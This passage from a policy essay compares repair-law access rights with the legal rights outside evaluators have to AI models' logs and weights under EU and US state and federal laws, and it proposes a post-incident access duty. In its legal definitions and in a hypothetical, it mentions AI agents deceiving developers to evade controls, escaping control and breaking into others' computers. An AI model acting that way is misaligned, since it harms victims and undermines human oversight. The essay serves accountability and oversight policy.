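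Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not look at the evaluators' results or train on their test questions without permission. These are good terms for testing, but the developer sets the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate. The promise doesn't cover records of what the model did for other people.

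Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving researchers a right of access. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The regulator then orders the platform to provide data she needs to study systemic risks. If the platform objects that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security, it must suggest another way to provide what she needs. She must publish her results free of charge. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025.

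A separate part of article 40 covers public data, such as posts anyone can read. The Commission enforced it for the first time in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One breach was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that forbade them to collect public data automatically. X has challenged the decision in court. The fine came more than two years after X's duties began, a delay that would take up most of a three-year research grant.

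Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act wouldn't help most AI evaluators even if the Commission classed a chatbot's search function as a very large online search engine. They could request data about the search function's effects on society, but the article doesn't cover running new tests on the model.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties.

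SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Goyal and colleagues report that the July attack on Hugging Face therefore didn't trigger mandatory reporting.

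New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state passed the Act with an audit requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. New York's electronics repair law had also lost several of its strongest terms between the legislature's vote and the governor's final version.

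Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, closely follows the California and New York laws but adds a compulsory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the job, though the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

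The public gets a redacted version of the Illinois audit. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, although the developer must keep it. A regulator that suspects an improper redaction would therefore need another legal basis to obtain the missing text. Deere, by contrast, must give the FTC access to its records on five days' notice.

California's law on companion chatbots, known as Adam's Law, covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. Operators that let children use their chatbots must have an independent child-safety audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

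*SB 1119*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives the auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary" but doesn't mention access to the model. The operator may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies. An auditor could therefore read the operator's account of how its chatbot handles talk of suicide but would have no legal right to test the chatbot itself. Anyone can test it through an ordinary account, but the operator might treat the tests as misuse.

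In September 2026 California also set up a framework for outside assessments of AI through SB 813 and a state registry of AI auditors through AB 1405, according to CIO Dive. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and AB 1405 determines which applies, but both give the auditor the same documents. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents SB 813 as a response to inaction in Washington.

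### The proposals in Washington

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action beyond referral to two committees. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside review. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also retain a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. This second review prevents the developer from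 passing just by following a weak framework.

The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer may impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules. The verifier must describe any important limit on its access in its report. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. Officials can also review redactions in the public version. These terms are much stronger than the ones Transluce and Apollo accepted from OpenAI, except that the developer still chooses and hires the verifier.

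Unlike California's law, the bill also counts theft of weights or loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and the government could then order an extra assessment.

The sponsors published an earlier draft in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry critics objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The July bill would also stop states from setting their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets but says laws protecting minors would survive, so Adam's Law probably would too.

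Just before the June draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported. The government has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether federal testers get activations or only early API access, or what happens if a model does badly in a test.

### The duties side by side

| Law or agreement | Who may claim | What they get | Terms | Channel | Main exemptions | Who enforces |
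|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts car law, 2012–13 | Owners and independent shops | Dealers' repair information and tools | Fair and reasonable price | The car's port and standard tools | Most telematics | Owners and shops can sue after 30 days' notice |
| Deere settlement, 2026 | Owners, lessees and independent repairers | The equivalent of dealers' repair resources | Fair and reasonable price | Deere's repair software | Deere's intellectual property, and tools few dealers have | FTC and five states, through a court |
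| EU AI Act, articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents and access to the model, including weights | Reasoned request with a deadline | The Commission specifies it | Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer accepts | Model queries, chain of thought, a version with few safeguards | Free | API, site visit or supplied hardware | Models about as safe as an earlier one | The Commission, indirectly |
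| Digital Services Act, article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Platform data | Free, for research on systemic risks | The regulator specifies it | Platform may propose a substitute | The Commission and national regulators |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State agencies | Incident reports. Frameworks are public | Deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours | Reports to the state | Incidents outside the narrow definition | Attorneys general |
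| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer's security rules | The developer largely decides | Redactions in the public report | Attorney general |
| Adam's Law | An auditor the operator hires | Documentation only | Operator may ban notes and copies | The operator largely decides | Smaller companies until 2032 | Public prosecutors |
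| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Narrowly tailored security rules | Unspecified | Developers below the spending and revenue thresholds | Federal and participating state attorneys general |
| Federal pre-release review | Federal agencies | Unpublished | Voluntary | Unpublished | Unpublished | Nobody |

Repair laws let the people who need access claim it themselves. AI laws usually give that right to an official or to a contractor of the company being examined. Some restriction makes sense, but the Digital Services Act shows that a regulator can vet applicants without letting the company choose who gets access.

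The penalties also differ. If a developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, refused access for 30 days, it would risk a penalty of $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act, or $30 million in total. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $1.1 billion for this company. A developer might accept the American penalty to keep a damaging log private, although a court could also order it to comply.

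### One incident under each law

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent breaks into a medical supplier's computers. The supplier spends $2 million on repairs, but nobody is hurt. An investigator from a non-profit asks the developer for the agent's raw logs and for permission to query the model.

Under California's SB 53, the developer might not have to report the incident. No one was injured, and the $2 million loss is 0.2 per cent of the damage threshold. The incident would meet the law's definition only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Any report would go to the state, and neither SB 53 nor New York's law would give the investigator access to the logs or the model.

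In Illinois, an auditor could ask for the logs from 2028 if they were necessary to check whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor's right to "materials" doesn't clearly include running new queries, and the investigator has no claim unless the developer hires her.

Adam's Law wouldn't apply, because the agent isn't a companion chatbot. If a companion chatbot had led a child to serious self-harm, the operator, once it knew of the harm, would have to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The law also doesn't stop parents from using California's privacy law to request their child's data. A parent might therefore get the conversation, much as a car owner can get a fault code, but not the model's hidden reasoning or permission to test the model.

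The European Commission has the best chance of getting both, because it could demand the logs under article 91 of the AI Act and query the model under article 92. But the Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the EU market, so the developer could argue that an unreleased agent falls outside it. The Commission would also have to appoint the investigator, and she couldn't publish her findings without its agreement.

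She could apply for access under the code of practice only after the model's release. She could then run her own queries and read the reasoning they produced, but she would still have no right to the logs of the attack. The Digital Services Act would give her no access rights, because the agent is not a platform.

If the FRONTIER Act were in force, the attack would probably count as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the term. The government could order an assessment, and the verifier could see the logs. The verifier's right of access to "systems" probably covers queries too, but the developer might argue that existing test results were enough. The investigator could take part only if the verifier employed her or subcontracted her organisation. A voluntary review before release gives no rights after an incident.

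No existing law entitles an investigator to both the logs and the ability to query the model at her own request. The August investigators got most of the logs because OpenAI agreed, and they were never able to query the main model. By contrast, a farmer whose combine stops in a field can read its fault codes that afternoon without asking the FTC.

### A repair-style duty after an incident

A legislature could write a duty that yields both the logs and the model in eight plain clauses:

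1. This duty applies when an AI model enters somebody else's computer without permission, escapes its developer's control, or causes death, serious injury or more than $1 million in damage. It covers models in testing and internal use.
2. The developer must report the incident within 72 hours. It must keep the complete raw logs, including the model's reasoning, and a working copy of each model involved for two years.
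3. An independent body admits outside evaluators. Any of them may ask it to open an investigation, and it must answer within five working days.
4. Once an investigation opens, the developer has ten working days to give the evaluator the same records, tools and access as its own investigators. The minimum is the raw logs and the ability to query each model, with control over the exact text and with token probabilities.
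5. The weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer may not read the evaluator's queries, but the body may inspect them if it suspects misuse.
6. The developer may withhold a trade secret only if the evaluator does not need it to answer the questions under investigation. The body settles disputes within ten working days.
7. The evaluator chooses the questions and publishes the findings. The developer may ask the body to remove personal data, unfixed security flaws and trade secrets, but not conclusions.
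8. The regulator may fine a developer that refuses access. An evaluator may also ask a court to enforce the duty.

The fourth clause combines repair law's equal-access rule with a minimum, without a threshold like the one in Deere's settlement. The fifth draws on the Commission's power to switch off logging. The eighth follows Massachusetts law, under which a garage can enforce its rights without waiting for the attorney general to act.

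Brundage and colleagues also want audits to respond to serious incidents. They suggest showing the most sensitive material on site and only to part of the audit team. The independent body could use that method to settle many disputes under the sixth clause.

### Costs and objections

Storing the text that a developer's internal agents produce would be cheap. If they produced a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, 90 days of text would take up 360 terabytes. Storing that would cost $7,200 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte. Running an old model to answer queries would cost more, about $138,000 for 30 days on 64 processors at $3 an hour each. A company that spends billions on AI can afford this, but a small laboratory might not be able to, so the law could exempt small developers from everything except preserving evidence.

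Staff time would probably cost more than either. Engineers would have to find the records, explain them and keep an outdated model running. Taxpayers would also have to fund the independent body unless developers paid for it through a levy.

Developers could reasonably object that clause 1 covers too much. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 entered a system it shouldn't, the company would have ten incidents to report every day, most of them trivial. The body could accept reports of minor incidents in batches and investigate only a few, but evaluators would then depend on its judgement.

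Security is a more serious objection. A model that has broken into one company's computers might try again when an evaluator queries it. The developer would need to run it on machines with no internet connection, and without the tools it used in the attack unless the investigation required them. If this still seemed too dangerous, the body could postpone the queries and release the logs first. The body should make that decision itself, since a developer could call any embarrassing model too dangerous to test.

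Logs can also contain other people's private information. The agent in the example may have copied patients' details from the medical supplier, and customers' logs may include private conversations. The developer could mask names and numbers before handing over the logs, and the body could compare a sample with the originals to check that nothing else was removed. Masking would take time and might remove useful evidence.

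Developers may also fear that victims will use the findings to sue them. The law could reduce that fear by barring the use of the report in damages claims, as it does with air accident reports.

American courts might also limit how quickly a law could force companies to hand over records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to seek neutral review first. The independent body's review would help answer this objection, but the law should also let a developer go to court before the deadline.

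If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a state probably couldn't adopt this duty for catastrophic risks. Congress would have to add the outside evaluator's claim to the bill.
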